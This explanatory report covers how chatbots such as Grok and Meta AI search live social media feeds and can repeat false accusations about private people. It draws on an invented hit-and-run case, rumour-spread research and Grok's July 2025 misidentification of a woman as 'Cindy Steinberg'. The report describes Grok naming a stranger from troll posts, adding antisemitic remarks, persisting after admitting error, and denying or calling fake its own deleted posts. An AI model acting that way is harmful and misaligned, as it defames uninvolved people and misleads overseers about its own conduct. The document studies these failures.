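# Chatbots that read live social media and repeat accusations about private people

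## How a chatbot reads a live feed and answers in public

A chatbot such as Grok or Meta AI runs on a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text that writes its answer piece by piece, based on the text it is given. Training ends well before the public can use the model, so the model alone has no information about events from the same day. Developers address this with retrieval, in which software searches for documents or posts related to a question and gives them to the model before it answers. Some chatbots search a live feed, the stream of posts on a social platform, where new posts become searchable within seconds. Grok, the chatbot built into the platform X, does this and also answers in public. Any user can tag it in a thread, and its reply appears underneath for everyone to read. Grok's maker, xAI, changed its name in 2026 after joining SpaceX.

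Recent posts are often the best source for train delays or football scores. But when posts falsely accuse a named person, the chatbot may repeat the accusation as fact. Private individuals, meaning those with no public role in the matter, are the most exposed to this.

In an invented case, a driver knocks a cyclist off the road in a market town at six in the evening and speeds away. Twenty minutes later an account with a few dozen followers writes on X that the driver was Nora Tellwright, a receptionist at a local dental practice. The accusation is false. Tellwright was at work, and the account's owner has only noticed that her car is the same colour. By half past seven about forty accounts have repeated her name. One adds a staff photograph from the practice's website, and another falsely says that the police have confirmed the accusation. A stranger two hundred miles away replies to a news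 post about the crash, tagging Grok and asking who the driver was. Grok answers that it was Nora Tellwright. People share screenshots of the answer. By morning callers are threatening the practice, and two days later the police arrest somebody else.

### From the question to the published answer

Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026), in *Asking Grok*, studied 169,137 public exchanges with Grok from March to May 2025, when Grok 3 was xAI's current model, and found that users wrote 79.8% of their requests as replies inside existing threads. Earlier posts in a thread can shape the chatbot's answer before it begins any search. In July 2025 xAI blamed a run of offensive replies on an instruction to follow the user's tone and context, which it said had made the public account stick to earlier posts in a thread, including unsavoury ones.

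The model then turns the question into search queries. According to xAI's *X Search*, the documentation for outside developers as it stood in October 2026, with Grok 4.7 as the example model, four functions are available, and the model picks which to call and how often:

- a keyword search, sorted by "Top" or "Latest";
- a search by meaning, which also finds posts that use different words;
- a search for users by name or description;
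- a fetch of one post together with its parent posts and replies.

The public Grok account may use different settings from the version xAI sells to developers, but the order of the steps is unlikely to differ much.

The search query may contain "driver", "cyclist" and the name of the town, but it leaves out the identity of the asker, who could be the person who started the rumour. The phrasing of the question also affects the results. If a user asks "Was it Nora Tellwright?", the query includes her name and the search returns posts that contain it. Nearly all of those posts will be accusations, because people with no reason to suspect a dental receptionist do not post about her.

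The sort order determines which posts the chatbot reads. "Latest" puts the newest copies first and pushes the post from 6.20 down the list, although its author is the only person who could say where the claim came from. "Top", which on X broadly means posts that have drawn a response, favours copies from popular accounts. Both orders obscure the claim's provenance, the record of who posted it first, when, and who only copied it. In a sample usage record in xAI's documentation, two searches returned 44 posts and three user profiles. In Tellwright's case, 44 posts could include all forty copies. Looking up users is a separately priced function, so a model can read dozens of posts without retrieving anything about how old an author's account is or what else it has posted.

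A developer can limit a search to up to 20 named accounts or exclude up to 20, which would keep out a known liar. But these filters apply only to searches by keyword or meaning. They don't apply when the chatbot fetches a thread, so an excluded account's posts can still come back with the rest of the conversation. Image reading is also off unless the developer switches it on, so if the police publish their denial as a picture of a typed statement, the search may find the post but miss the denial.

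Meta AI appears to work similarly. The software developer Willison (2026) reports in *Meta's new model is Muse Spark* asking the chatbot in April 2026 which tools it had and getting descriptions of 16. One tool searched Instagram, Threads and Facebook posts by meaning, with settings for a post's author and for users who had commented on it or liked it. Those settings could in principle help trace a claim to its source. The list is weaker evidence than company documentation because the chatbot generated it, but it fits what Meta has announced.

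Next, the retrieved posts enter the model's context, the single run of text from which it writes. Someone reading the posts on a screen can see a profile picture, a follower count and perhaps earlier posts that suggest the account is unreliable. Much of this may be missing from the context, where a joke, a guess and a police statement appear one after another in the same plain text. An impostor account, which poses as a particular real person, often with stolen photographs, can look just like that person. Forty copies of one guess can be mistaken for forty witness accounts, and models have a repetition bias, a tendency to favour a claim because it appears more often in the text.

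Replies on X are short, and when the model writes one, the words that attribute a claim to its source are the easiest to leave out. "An account with a few dozen followers alleges that the driver was Nora Tellwright" becomes "The driver was Nora Tellwright." xAI's search tool returns citations with the answer, and a reader who opens them will find real posts, but the links do not show that thirty-nine of the forty posts were copied from the other one.

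When Grok repeats an accusation in a public reply, the accusation appears under the name of the platform's own chatbot. Bobek and colleagues measured a median of 2.68 minutes between request and reply. The reply is also a new post on X, so a later search can retrieve it. If a second user later asks whether there is any confirmation, the search may return Grok's earlier reply, along with posts saying that Grok has confirmed the name, and an unsupported guess would then appear to have a second source.

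Something similar has happened to Grok itself. In July 2025, as Willison recorded, xAI explained why Grok 4 gave strange answers when users asked for its surname. It had none, so it searched the internet and picked up a viral meme in which Grok had called itself "MechaHitler", which meant that an earlier output had become a source for new ones. xAI then added an instruction, which Willison also reproduced, that outside sources on the web and X "cannot be trusted" on questions about Grok's own identity, behaviour or preferences. The instruction covers only questions about Grok, so Grok can still use the same posts to answer a question about Nora Tellwright.

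### Three kinds of error

Grok's false reply about Tellwright relayed a claim from the posts it had retrieved. Two other faults can produce a reply that looks the same to the accused person, but they need different fixes.

Relaying is a failure to judge sources. *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity*, a review by Xiong, Jiang and colleagues (2026), distinguishes between whether a claim is true, whether traceable and credible evidence supports it, and whether the accounts behind it are authentic. Grok's answer about Tellwright is easy to trace because anyone can open the posts, but none of them is credible evidence, and the claim is false. To prevent this kind of error, a chatbot has to weigh where a claim began, wait for a better source, or decline to name anyone.

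Misidentification means attaching the wrong person's name or face to an event, and it can happen even when every retrieved post is true. Suppose the police do name the arrested driver, and the driver is another Nora Tellwright, from the next county. A search for users by name finds the receptionist, and the chatbot links her workplace to the arrest. Photographs can cause the same mistake. Bobek and colleagues give "Who is in this picture?" as a typical request for information, and a chatbot that answers from a resemblance, or from someone else's guess in a caption, may name a stranger. Better judgement about which posts to believe would not help much with the two Noras. The chatbot needs to check that the name, the face and the event belong to one person, and refuse to answer when the check fails.

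In a fabrication, the model states something false that none of its sources contain. For example, Grok might add that Tellwright has a previous conviction for dangerous driving, which nobody had posted. Developers can compare each sentence of the draft with the retrieved text and remove whatever the text doesn't support. This works well against fabrications, but it can't catch a relayed accusation such as "The driver was Nora Tellwright", because forty posts support it. A test that measures only faithfulness to sources would give that answer a perfect score.

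One reply can contain all three faults, and a reader who sees only the reply often cannot tell them apart. Distinguishing them requires a record of what the search returned at the time, and users may have since deleted the posts.

### Why private people are a special case

A search on a senator's name can return years of news reports, voting records and interviews alongside any false posts, and within an hour or two reporters will have asked the senator's office for a reply. Before 6.20 that evening, the web held perhaps two pages about Nora Tellwright: the dental practice's staff list and the results of a charity run. Neither is relevant to the crash. Nobody had written that she did not hit a cyclist, because until that evening nobody had a reason to.

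In rough numbers, invented like the case itself, forty false posts about a senator who already has 4,000 other pages and posts would make up about 1% of what there is to find. The same forty would make up 95% for Tellwright, who has only two other pages. Search engines rank results rather than drawing them at random, so a chatbot won't read pages and posts in exactly these proportions. But ranking can only promote a reliable page if one exists. For a private person, there may be none in the first hours, and then a search returns only the burst of posts.

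Careful reporting can make the search results for Tellwright's name more one-sided. A newspaper that properly waits for the police before naming a suspect adds nothing to those results in the meantime, while the accounts that name her are the ones that did not wait. Reputable outlets are as silent about a false accusation as about one they have yet to confirm. A chatbot that treats a lack of contradiction as evidence for a claim will therefore tend to give false accusations too much credence.

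Tellwright is also badly placed to respond. She may have no account on X, and if she opens one to deny the story, her denial will be a single post from a new account with no followers, which looks unreliable by most rules of thumb. United States defamation law gives private individuals more protection than it gives public figures, but a lawsuit comes long after the chatbot's reply.

This argument is inferred from how search works, and it has a limit. Posts about a local accident may include a police appeal for witnesses or a neighbour's account of seeing a different car. A search for the crash can find these posts, but a search for the accused person's name would miss them. The wording of a chatbot's search may therefore matter more for private people than for anyone else.

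### Public replies and private answers

A false sentence does different damage in a public thread than in a private chat. Strangers can read the public reply, and later searches can retrieve it. Tellwright or a friend can also find it, keep a copy and complain about it, and other users can contradict it underneath.

Most public replies reach very few people. In the data that Bobek and colleagues gathered, X had displayed the median Grok reply 44 times, and it had no likes, reposts or replies. They conclude that Grok may function more as a private resource than as a public intervention. That seems right for the typical request, but the median doesn't describe the rare reply under a post that millions are reading. Even 44 displays may be enough to harm a receptionist in a market town if some of the readers are her patients.

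A private answer reaches one person, and the accused cannot find it. It stays out of the feed unless the user pastes it there, so the chatbot is less likely to use it later as a source. But a thousand people can separately ask the same question and get the same false name, and nobody outside the company will see how many did. It is hard to say whether public or private answers do more harm overall, because outsiders can collect only the public ones.

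### Which chatbots search which platforms

Grok has the most direct access to X. Because xAI also sells the search tool to developers, an answer built on X posts can appear in an app with no visible connection to X. Connecting other companies' models to X takes more work. Pydantic's *X Search*, a manual page for a toolkit that programmers use to build AI agents, notes that the toolkit has no default substitute for X search outside xAI's models. Developers can still build the connection themselves, since X lets any developer search the last seven days of posts, up to 100 per request. Bobek and colleagues mention another assistant that answers on X, an automated account called AskPerplexity from the AI search company Perplexity.

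Meta AI covers Facebook, Instagram and Threads, Meta's rival to X. According to *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026), Meta's announcement of the model behind it, the chatbot uses public posts to help answer questions about places and trending topics. The tool description that Willison obtained was broader, covering any post since January 2025 that the user has permission to view. If that is accurate, an accusation in a closed group could appear in a private answer to one of its members. In June 2026 Meta added AI Mode to Facebook. According to Meta's *New AI Tools to Help You Make Things Happen on Facebook* (2026), AI Mode bases its answers on what people are saying publicly in places like Groups and Reels. The Next Web's *Facebook now has an AI search engine* adds Marketplace listings to the sources. People use public neighbourhood groups to find plumbers, and would also use them to discuss who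 hit the cyclist.

Meta AI's answers were mostly private until May 2026, when Meta began testing public replies on Threads, much like Grok's. EMARKETER's *Threads adds Meta AI replies* lists the test countries as Argentina, Malaysia, Mexico, Saudi Arabia and Singapore. Social Media Today reported that the person asking must have a public account, that replies are text only, and that anyone in the app can read them through the chatbot's profile. Some users complained that they could not block it. Engadget's *Hey @meta.ai is that true?* explained that they can mute the account and hide its replies under their own posts, and raised the question of whether users could manipulate the feature as they had Grok. Muting the account or hiding its replies would do little for Tellwright, whose accusers are writing under other people's posts.

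Private use has spread faster than public use. *All Threads users can now DM Meta AI* (Fielding, 2026) reports that the chatbot became available in private messages to everyone on Threads in July 2026. Meta was still testing public replies in several markets at that point, according to the Ukrainian news report *Користувачі Threads тепер можуть спілкуватися з Meta AI у своїх особистих повідомленнях* (Сизов, 2026). Meta has also been testing "side chats", in which a member of a group chat gets a private answer based on what the group is discussing.

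ChatGPT's known source of social media posts is Reddit. A partnership in May 2024 gave OpenAI access to Reddit's data service, which supplies posts in real time. Google had signed a $60 million agreement with Reddit that January, which Fortune (2024) described as meant to help train language models. The risks differ because a post used only for training cannot affect an answer until a new model comes out, while one that a chatbot fetches on request can appear in an answer the same evening. Licences can also cover fetched posts. According to Fortune, Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, had earlier declined to discuss the details of the Google deal but said that typical terms can govern how long a Reddit summary may appear in a Google search.

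## How false accusations spread among people online

People wrongly accused strangers on social media long before chatbots could read the posts. One of the best-documented cases followed the Boston Marathon bombing of April 2013, when users of Twitter (now X) falsely named a missing university student as one of the bombers. The student had died weeks before the attack.

### The missing student in Boston

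The two bombs killed three people and injured 264. Three days later, at 5:10 p.m., the FBI published pictures of two unknown suspects and asked the public for help. The 22-year-old student had been missing since mid-March, and his family had been using social media to look for him. *Rumors, False Flags, and Digital Vigilantes* (Starbird, Maddock and colleagues, 2014) traces how people online came to link him to the bombing. Within a few hours, several users, including a former classmate, wrote that he looked like one of the suspects, and users of the discussion site Reddit took up the idea in a thread. From 8 p.m. to 2 a.m., one to three tweets a minute linked him to the bombing, most of them speculative.

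At 2.43 a.m. a user wrote that the Boston police had identified the suspects, and named the student as one of the two. Seven minutes later another user attributed the same names to the police radio scanner. Both posts were false. Between 2.40 and 3 a.m. the number of false tweets per ten minutes rose from 40 to 4,690, and some established news outlets repeated the claim. At about 6.40 the FBI named the real suspects, two brothers, and within a few hours the false tweets had almost stopped.

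The name had been circulating all evening, so the jump probably came more from the new wording. Any reader can check the guess "He looks like the man in the photograph" by looking at the photograph, but a reader at home can't check "The police have identified him" and has less reason to doubt it. The account that invented a police confirmation against Nora Tellwright made the same change in wording.

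Starbird and colleagues collected about 10.6 million tweets from 4.7 million accounts by searching for words such as "boston" and "blast". They then picked three false rumours and sorted every distinct tweet about them by hand.

| False rumour | Tweets spreading it | Tweets correcting it | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| An eight-year-old girl died running the marathon | 90,668 | 2,046 | 44 to 1 |
| Government agents or contractors staged the attack | 3,793 | 212 | 18 to 1 |
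| The missing student was a bomber | 22,819 | 4,485 | 5 to 1 |

Mendoza, Poblete and Castillo had earlier found about one denial for each false tweet after the 2010 earthquake in Chile, which encouraged the idea that crowds correct themselves. The Boston ratio of five false tweets to each correction is much less encouraging, and it understates the imbalance while the accusation was spreading, because people went on posting corrections and drawing lessons long after it had faded. Anyone searching the student's name at 3 a.m. would have found a far higher proportion of false tweets. Corrections had begun to overtake the false tweets before the FBI's announcement, although gaps in the data rule out an exact account.

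Gupta, Lamba and Kumaraguru classed 29% of nearly 8 million tweets from the same week as rumours and fake content and 20% as accurate information, according to Smithsonian magazine's *In the Wake of the Boston Marathon Bombing, Twitter Was Full of Lies*. Most of the rest was opinion.

### What people do before a rumour is settled

Starbird and colleagues chose rumours they already knew to be false. To learn whether people can tell true rumours from false ones in time, researchers need to study both kinds and separate posts made before the answer came out from those made afterwards. Zubiaga, Liakata and colleagues did this in *Analysing How People Orient to and Spread Rumours in Social Media* (2016), using nine news stories from 2014 and 2015, including the Sydney café siege, the Germanwings crash and a hoax that a footballer had Ebola. Journalists on the team picked out rumours from widely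 retweeted posts and, where they could, marked the tweet that settled each one. Paid annotators then labelled 4,842 tweets in 330 conversation threads, of which 159 concerned rumours that proved true, 68 concerned false ones and 103 concerned rumours that were never settled.

The median true rumour took about two hours to settle, and the median false one took more than 14. Disproving a claim is usually harder than confirming it, so false claims stay unsettled for longer, during the period when people are keenest to share. Early posts that supported an unsettled rumour drew the most retweets, most of them within the first 20 minutes, and denials drew the fewest. None of the widely shared posts that started the threads in the study denied a false rumour before it was settled.

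In the replies, too, supporters outnumbered doubters while a rumour was unresolved, whether it later proved true or false, even though the researchers counted requests for more evidence as denials. Denials outnumbered support only for false rumours that someone had already debunked. Before they were resolved, true rumours attracted slightly more support than false ones, but the size of that gap is hard to judge because the paper's printed formula cannot produce the negative values reported with it.

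The usual signs of reliability also did little to help people tell true rumours from false ones. Before a rumour was confirmed or disproved, tweets about false rumours offered evidence, such as a link or a picture, about as often as tweets about true ones, and sounded about as certain. Accounts with a high ratio of followers to accounts followed tended to support both kinds of rumour, and those with the highest ratios were mostly news organisations. Individual annotators' judgements matched the majority label only 62% of the time, so small differences in this data deserve little weight, but the preference for supporting rumours over denying them was not small.

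### How far false stories travel

In a much larger study, *The spread of true and false news online*, Vosoughi, Roy and Aral (2018) traced how stories investigated by six fact-checking organisations spread on Twitter from 2006 to 2017. They analysed about 126,000 cascades, spread by some 3 million people. A cascade is one original tweet and the unbroken chain of retweets that follows from it.

Vosoughi and colleagues found that true stories on Twitter rarely reached more than 1,000 people, while the top 1% of false cascades (chains of retweets) routinely reached between 1,000 and 100,000. True stories took about six times as long as false ones to reach 1,500 people. False stories were 70% more likely to be retweeted, even after the researchers accounted for the age, activity and following of the account that posted them. Automated accounts sped up true and false stories about equally, which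 suggests that human choices caused the difference. The researchers suspect that novelty plays a part, though they don't claim that it causes retweets. False stories differed more from what users had seen in the previous 60 days, and replies to them expressed more surprise and disgust.

The main data included only cascades that somebody had replied to with a link to a fact-checking site, and fact-checkers do not choose stories at random. The researchers therefore had three students check a further 13,240 cascades that no fact-checker had covered. The results were nearly identical, which answers much of the concern about selection bias. The researchers also mention in a note an earlier study of about 4,000 Facebook rumours, in which true rumours got more shares than false ones. They discount it because it was smaller and its data ended before false news grew after 2013.

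Later work has narrowed the finding but not overturned it. Juul and Ugander (2021), quoted in *A Re-Conceptualization of Online Misinformation Diffusion* (2022), concluded that true and false news spread by similar mechanisms and differ mainly in "basic infectiousness". If each reader is slightly more likely to pass a story on, it will produce a larger and deeper cascade of reshares, even if it spreads by the same mechanism as other stories. *A study on information disorders on social networks* (2023) found that on Chilean Twitter, during the country's mass protests and the pandemic, false content reached its first 3,000 users in two hours and true content in six. However, some of the differences in the shape of the cascades were not statistically significant. *Emotions explain differences in the diffusion of true vs. false social media rumors* (2021) found that false cascades lasted about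 150 hours on average and true ones about 72.

*A Re-Conceptualization of Online Misinformation Diffusion* compares this kind of sharing to gossip, which people pass on for social reasons, often without much concern for whether it is true. On that view, forty reposts of Tellwright's name would not mean that forty people think she did it.

### Why repetition persuades

Readers who do not repost an accusation may still come to believe it. People tend to rate a statement as truer if they have seen it before, which is called the illusory truth effect. The usual explanation is that a familiar statement is easier to process, and people take that ease as a sign of truth. Language models have a comparable repetition bias, though the cause may be different.

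Hassan and Barber (2021), in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, tested how much each repetition of a statement adds to its perceived truth. In their second experiment, 57 adults read obscure but plausible trivia, such as the length of a giraffe's pregnancy. Each statement stayed on the screen for four seconds, and participants then rated how interesting it was, so nothing prompted them to consider whether it was true. Some statements appeared once and others 9, 18 or 27 times, in random order. A week later, participants saw the same statements mixed with new ones and rated their truth from 1 to 6. The average rating was 3.64 for new statements, 4.26 for statements seen once, and 4.78, 4.72 and 4.87 for those seen 9, 18 and 27 times.

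A single viewing therefore raised the rating by 0.62 points, the next eight viewings together by 0.52, and the last eighteen by only 0.09. If accusations work the same way, most of the increase in belief happens the first few times someone scrolls past Tellwright's name. Every statement in the experiment was true, because the researchers did not want to plant false beliefs, but they cite earlier work in which repetition raised belief in unfamiliar true and false statements equally. The effect can also last, as Henderson, Simons and Barr (2021) showed in *The Trajectory of Truth*, where they found it in 567 people immediately, after a day, after a week and after a month.

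Repeating a statement makes it seem truer, but the average effect is modest. Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, pooled 182 studies with 31,184 participants and estimated the effect at 0.37 standard deviations, after correcting for the tendency of small studies to report large effects. It was only 0.17 for news headlines, which are closer to social media posts than trivia is. It shrank to 0.10 when people had to judge a statement's truth on first reading it. When people were given a sign that a statement was false the first time they saw it, the effect reversed, and repeated statements seemed less true than new ones. The type of sign seems to matter, since telling people afterwards that a statement was false worked well and a simple label did not, though few studies tested either.

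The closest experiment to a test of online accusations is by Pillai, Fazio and Effron (2023), in *Repeatedly Encountered Descriptions of Wrongdoing Seem More True but Less Unethical*. For 15 days they texted 607 people news headlines, including false ones about corporate wrongdoing, and on the sixteenth day asked them to rate headlines. False headlines that people had already received seemed truer to them than new ones. Vanderbilt University (2023) reports that truth ratings rose sharply after the first few views and then levelled off. Repetition also made the wrongdoing seem slightly less unethical (79.4 against 80.9 on a 100-point scale). These results may not carry over to accusations against named individuals, because the researchers had replaced every name with a phrase such as "tech CEO".

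### Five reports or one report five times

Repetition is sometimes a useful guide, since five people who each saw something are better evidence than one. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, measures how much better.

Suppose that before any report the odds that a certain person is guilty are 1 to 100, a probability of about 1%. Suppose also that a witness is three times as likely to name this person if they are guilty as if they are innocent. Each independent report then multiplies the odds by 3:

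odds after *n* independent reports = (1/100) × 3ⁿ

One report gives odds of 3 to 100, or about 3%. Two reports give 8%, three give 21%, and four give 45%. Five give odds of 243 to 100, or about 71%.

If only the first of the five saw anything and the other four copied the post, their copies don't change the odds, because they would have copied it whether or not it was true. The probability stays at about 3%, even after forty copies.

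Some reposts carry a little information. A neighbour might repost the name because she has noticed a fresh dent in the car. If each of the four copies multiplied the odds by 1.2, the probability would reach about 6%, far below 71%. It is also unclear whether heavy reposting should raise the odds at all. Zubiaga and colleagues found that early posts supporting an unsettled rumour drew more retweets when the rumour proved true, whereas Vosoughi and colleagues found that falsehoods were more likely to be retweeted. If false accusations were also more likely to be reposted, a burst of reposts would slightly lower the odds that the claim is true.

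People often miss the difference between copies and separate reports. In four experiments, Yousif, Aboody and Keil (2019), in *The Illusion of Consensus*, found that people were equally confident in a conclusion whether several sources had reached it independently or all relied on the same one. Connor Desai, Ransom and colleagues (2025), in *Limits of repetition in the illusion of consensus*, suspected that three or four sources were too few for the difference to show. They showed 132 people mock X posts in which news outlets quoted experts in favour of genetically modified crops. One group saw a different expert in each post, and the other saw the same expert quoted by different outlets. Confidence rose in both groups over the first four favourable posts, then kept rising among those who saw new experts and levelled off among those who saw the same one. A second experiment, with 146 people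 and posts against the crops, had much the same result.

So people can discount copies when they see enough of them and can see the source. Every mock post named its expert, which made the repetition easy to spot, but copies of an accusation often omit its source. Starbird and colleagues note that a tweet loses its connection to its author, time and context as it spreads. Wording can also reveal copies. *Characterizing Online Rumoring Behavior Using Multi-Dimensional Signatures* (Maddock, Starbird and colleagues, 2015) describes four Boston rumours using measures that include the variety of words and of linked websites. But people who rephrase a claim as they pass it on would make it look better supported than it is.

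### Where private people drop out of the data

Most of the field data come from Twitter before 2018. They predate Community Notes, X's system in which volunteers write corrections that appear under a post once raters who usually disagree find them helpful. They also predate the habit of asking Grok to name suspects, and Grok has sometimes named the wrong person. People or simple automated accounts wrote all of the posts in these studies, so the results describe what a chatbot is likely to find in a live feed but not what it will do with those posts.

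The methods also tend to exclude rumours about people like Tellwright. Fact-checking organisations have little reason to investigate a rumour about one dental receptionist, and Vosoughi and colleagues sorted their stories into topics such as politics, business and natural disasters, with no category for accusations against individuals. For the larger events, Zubiaga and colleagues considered only tweets with at least 100 retweets, so they could easily have missed a local rumour with forty posts. Such rumours may spread more slowly than those studied because fewer people care about them, or they may meet even less resistance, since fewer people know enough to object.

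The Boston student is the exception, a private person whose case researchers followed almost minute by minute. But his case was unusual because millions of people were watching and the FBI published the right names about four hours after the false police report. Tellwright had to wait two days for an arrest, and the police in a market town reach far fewer people than the FBI does.

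## The troll account that Grok took for a real woman

On 8 July 2025, an X user asked Grok to identify a woman in a video screenshot. Grok replied that she was "Cindy Steinberg" and accused her of celebrating the deaths of children in that month's Texas floods. The accusation was false. The remarks came from a troll account, which posts in bad faith to provoke people, often under an invented identity, and the woman had no known connection to them. News coverage focused on the antisemitic replies that followed, but Grok's first answer is one of the better-documented cases of a chatbot wrongly attributing posts from a live feed to a stranger.

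### The order of events

The floods killed more than two dozen children and counsellors at a Christian summer camp over the 4 July weekend. Someone using the name Cindy Steinberg then posted that they were glad there were fewer "colonizers" in the world and that white children were "just future fascists", as Wakerell-Cruz reports in *Elon Musk's Grok praises Hitler, posts violent, sexual content*. The posts drew a great deal of antisemitic abuse, according to Newser's *Musk's Chatbot Begins Calling Itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025), which summarises Rolling Stone's reporting.

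On the morning of Tuesday 8 July, another user posted a screenshot of a TikTok video in which a woman was reacting to a crude comment about women in the military. Mediaite's *Elon Musk's Grok Gets Extremely Anti-Semitic After Latest Update* reports that someone replied by asking Grok, "Who is this lady?" Grok named her as Cindy Steinberg, called her "a radical leftist", gave the troll account's handle and wrote that she was "gleefully celebrating" the children's deaths. It also made a remark about her surname that echoed an antisemitic meme. When users asked what the remark meant, Grok repeated the accusation along with stereotypes about Jews, and it was soon praising Hitler.

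Some reports differ on how the exchange began. Wakerell-Cruz and Newser describe users bringing Grok into the argument about the flood posts themselves. In that case, Grok would have been commenting on what an account had written rather than attaching the words to a stranger's face. The version with the screenshot has better support. Mediaite, The Daily Beast's *Elon Musk's New and Improved AI Tool Is Spouting Antisemitic Hate* and The Forward's *Calling itself 'MechaHitler,' Elon Musk's AI tool spreads antisemitic conspiracies* all describe it. Grok's answer also began "That's Cindy Steinberg", which fits a question about who is in a picture.

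Reporters soon found that the identification was wrong. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* traced what appears to be the same video to a TikTok post from as early as 2021, four years before the floods. According to Asianet Newsable, NBC News ran a reverse image search and found that the woman in the video wore a name tag with a different surname.

Several users told Grok that it had the wrong person and seemed to be drawing on far-right troll accounts. CBS News reports that Grok acknowledged the error several times but kept referring to Steinberg, sometimes later in the same conversation. That afternoon it stopped giving text answers in public. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025), an article on the fact-checking site PolitiFact, reports that at about 6 p.m. Eastern time Grok described its earlier posts as an error "from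 an earlier model iteration". That description doesn't fit the dates well, because Grok 3 was the current model all day and Musk replaced it with Grok 4 on 9 July.

### One name and several people

Grok's answer ran together several things that have to be kept apart:

- **The name.** "Cindy Steinberg", as the account used it, was apparently an invention. CBS News calls her "seemingly fictional".
- **The account.** It was real, and screenshots appear to show it calling the flood victims "future fascists". It has since disappeared from X, and who ran it remains unclear.
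- **The woman in the profile photograph.** She later said in a Facebook video that the account had used her picture without her knowledge, according to Wakerell-Cruz, who cites Rolling Stone.
- **The woman in the screenshot.** She was apparently somebody else again. NPR found no sign of a link between her and the account.
- **Real people called Cindy Steinberg.** The account's posts are no evidence against any of them.

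The troll account used a stolen photograph of a woman but, as far as is known, not her name, so it was not quite an impostor account.

A single correction would not have cleared everyone. Readers who learned only that the account was fake could still have believed that the woman in the screenshot ran it. If readers learned only that the screenshot showed somebody else, they could have searched for the "real" Cindy Steinberg and found a stranger with that name.

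Part of Grok's answer was also accurate. An account with that name and handle had written about "future fascists", and a fact-checker who looked up the quotation would have found it. But the answer treated the persona as a real woman, which was a failure to assess the source, and then misidentified the person in the picture as her.

### Troll posts as the source of the name

Grok 3 was already in public use in the spring of 2025, so its original training can't have included an account's remarks about the children's deaths that July. The account's handle, its phrase about fascists and the link to the floods must have reached the model after the floods. By far the most likely source is posts on X, which Grok either searched for or found in a thread.

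It is less clear which posts Grok read. Newser's summary suggests that it drew on the abuse aimed at the account as well as the account's own posts. That would explain the remark about the surname, because people on X already used the phrase "every damn time" in response to Jewish names, and the account's critics had an obvious reason to use it. The troll's own posts were cruel but probably didn't include the phrase.

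It is harder to explain how the name became attached to the screenshot. Grok may have matched the woman to the account's profile photograph, or it may not have compared faces at all. Engadget's *Grok sure seems antisemitic after its recent update* describes Grok mentioning Steinberg unprompted in other posts, which suggests that the name was appearing in its answers regardless of any picture. Many users were furious with one woman that day, so a search prompted by a vague question about "this lady" could easily have returned posts about her. Somebody in the thread may also have suggested the name before Grok did. Choosing between these explanations would require a record of what Grok retrieved, which xAI has not published.

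Grok's own accounts are no substitute for that record. When The Forward's reporter asked the private version of Grok why it had made the antisemitic claims, it repeatedly answered that it could not analyse the post because critical content was deleted or protected. In public, Grok had attributed them to Musk's "recent tweaks", but The Forward notes that such an explanation may only be a guess at what a correct answer would look like. Days earlier, Grok had called genuine screenshots of one of its deleted posts fake, according to Spitfire News' *Now Grok is lying about its own posts* (2025), and The Daily Dot (2025) cites a CNBC report that it later denied having posted the praise of Hitler.

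### The changed instructions

Many commentators blamed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives with each question. Over the holiday weekend, xAI had added a line telling Grok that it need not avoid "politically incorrect" claims, provided that they were "well substantiated". Another new line told it to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased.

The timing supports this explanation, and so does xAI's decision to remove the first line on Tuesday. Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute, which owns PolitiFact, told Czopek that a single sentence can fundamentally change how such systems respond. Grok's replies about Jewish people in Hollywood also allow a rough before-and-after comparison. In an earlier reply, Grok had criticised "antisemitic myths", according to NBC News, as cited in an article reproduced by the AI Incident Database. Axios' *Musk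 breaks silence on Grok's Nazi bender* (2025) records that by 5 July Grok was telling users that Jewish people dominated the studios' leadership.

But these lines explain the tone of the Steinberg answer better than its content. Neither was an instruction to identify people from pictures, and the requirement that claims be well substantiated should, if anything, have discouraged it. The line about media bias could matter a lot when news reports contradict posts on X, but it had little relevance here because no newspaper had yet reported that the woman in the screenshot was someone else.

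### xAI's own explanation

Musk's first explanation, on 9 July, was that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". That fits some of the later exchanges, in which users goaded Grok, but not the first, in which the question "Who is this lady?" contained no accusation.

xAI published a fuller statement late on Friday 11 July, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes at length. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, the company said, an update to the code that feeds the public Grok account had brought back a set of old instructions. The update stayed live for 16 hours and left Grok "susceptible to existing X user posts", including extremist ones. Sixteen hours from 11 p.m. Pacific is 6 p.m. Eastern the next day, which is when Czopek has Grok disowning its posts, and the Steinberg answer falls inside that window.

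The company said it had found the cause through "ablations", tests in which engineers remove parts of a system to see whether the bad behaviour stops. In a passage that Willison (2025) reproduces, it blamed three lines of Grok's instructions. The first was to tell it like it is and not to fear offending the politically correct. The second was to match the tone, context and language of the post it was answering. The third was to reply like a human, be engaging and avoid repeating what the original post already contained. xAI said these lines led Grok to put engagement ahead of its core values and to reinforce whatever leanings users had already brought to the thread, including hate speech.

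xAI's tests are in principle the best evidence anyone has offered, because its engineers could change one line at a time while everyone else was reasoning from timing. But xAI was investigating its own product, and it named the lines without giving any test results. Outsiders can't repeat the tests without the old code.

The statement also leaves some facts unexplained. The reply about Hollywood on 5 July came more than two days before the update. If NPR is right that xAI added the "politically incorrect" line on Sunday 6 July, the reply came before that change too. Something had evidently altered Grok's answers earlier, perhaps the improvement that Musk announced on 4 July. In the U.S. Senate's *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), dated 21 July, members of both houses of Congress asked xAI what tests it ran before its updates and whether any had given warning of the behaviour.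 The answers would help show whether the July failure came from one stray piece of code or from a longer series of changes.

The instruction to follow the thread also doesn't explain the first answer well, since the post above it was about women in the military, not floods. xAI's broader phrase about existing posts fits better. The line about being engaging without repeating the original post may still have contributed, since it could lead a model to supply a name when the honest reply would be "I can't tell who this is", though this is an inference that xAI has not confirmed. The instruction to follow the thread does help explain why Grok repeated the claim after acknowledging the error, because its own accusation was by then among the earlier posts.

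All of these causes probably contributed. Posts on X supplied the name and the accusation, and the instructions made Grok more likely to state them as fact and to add the insult. How much each cause contributed is unknown.

### Signals that could have exposed the account

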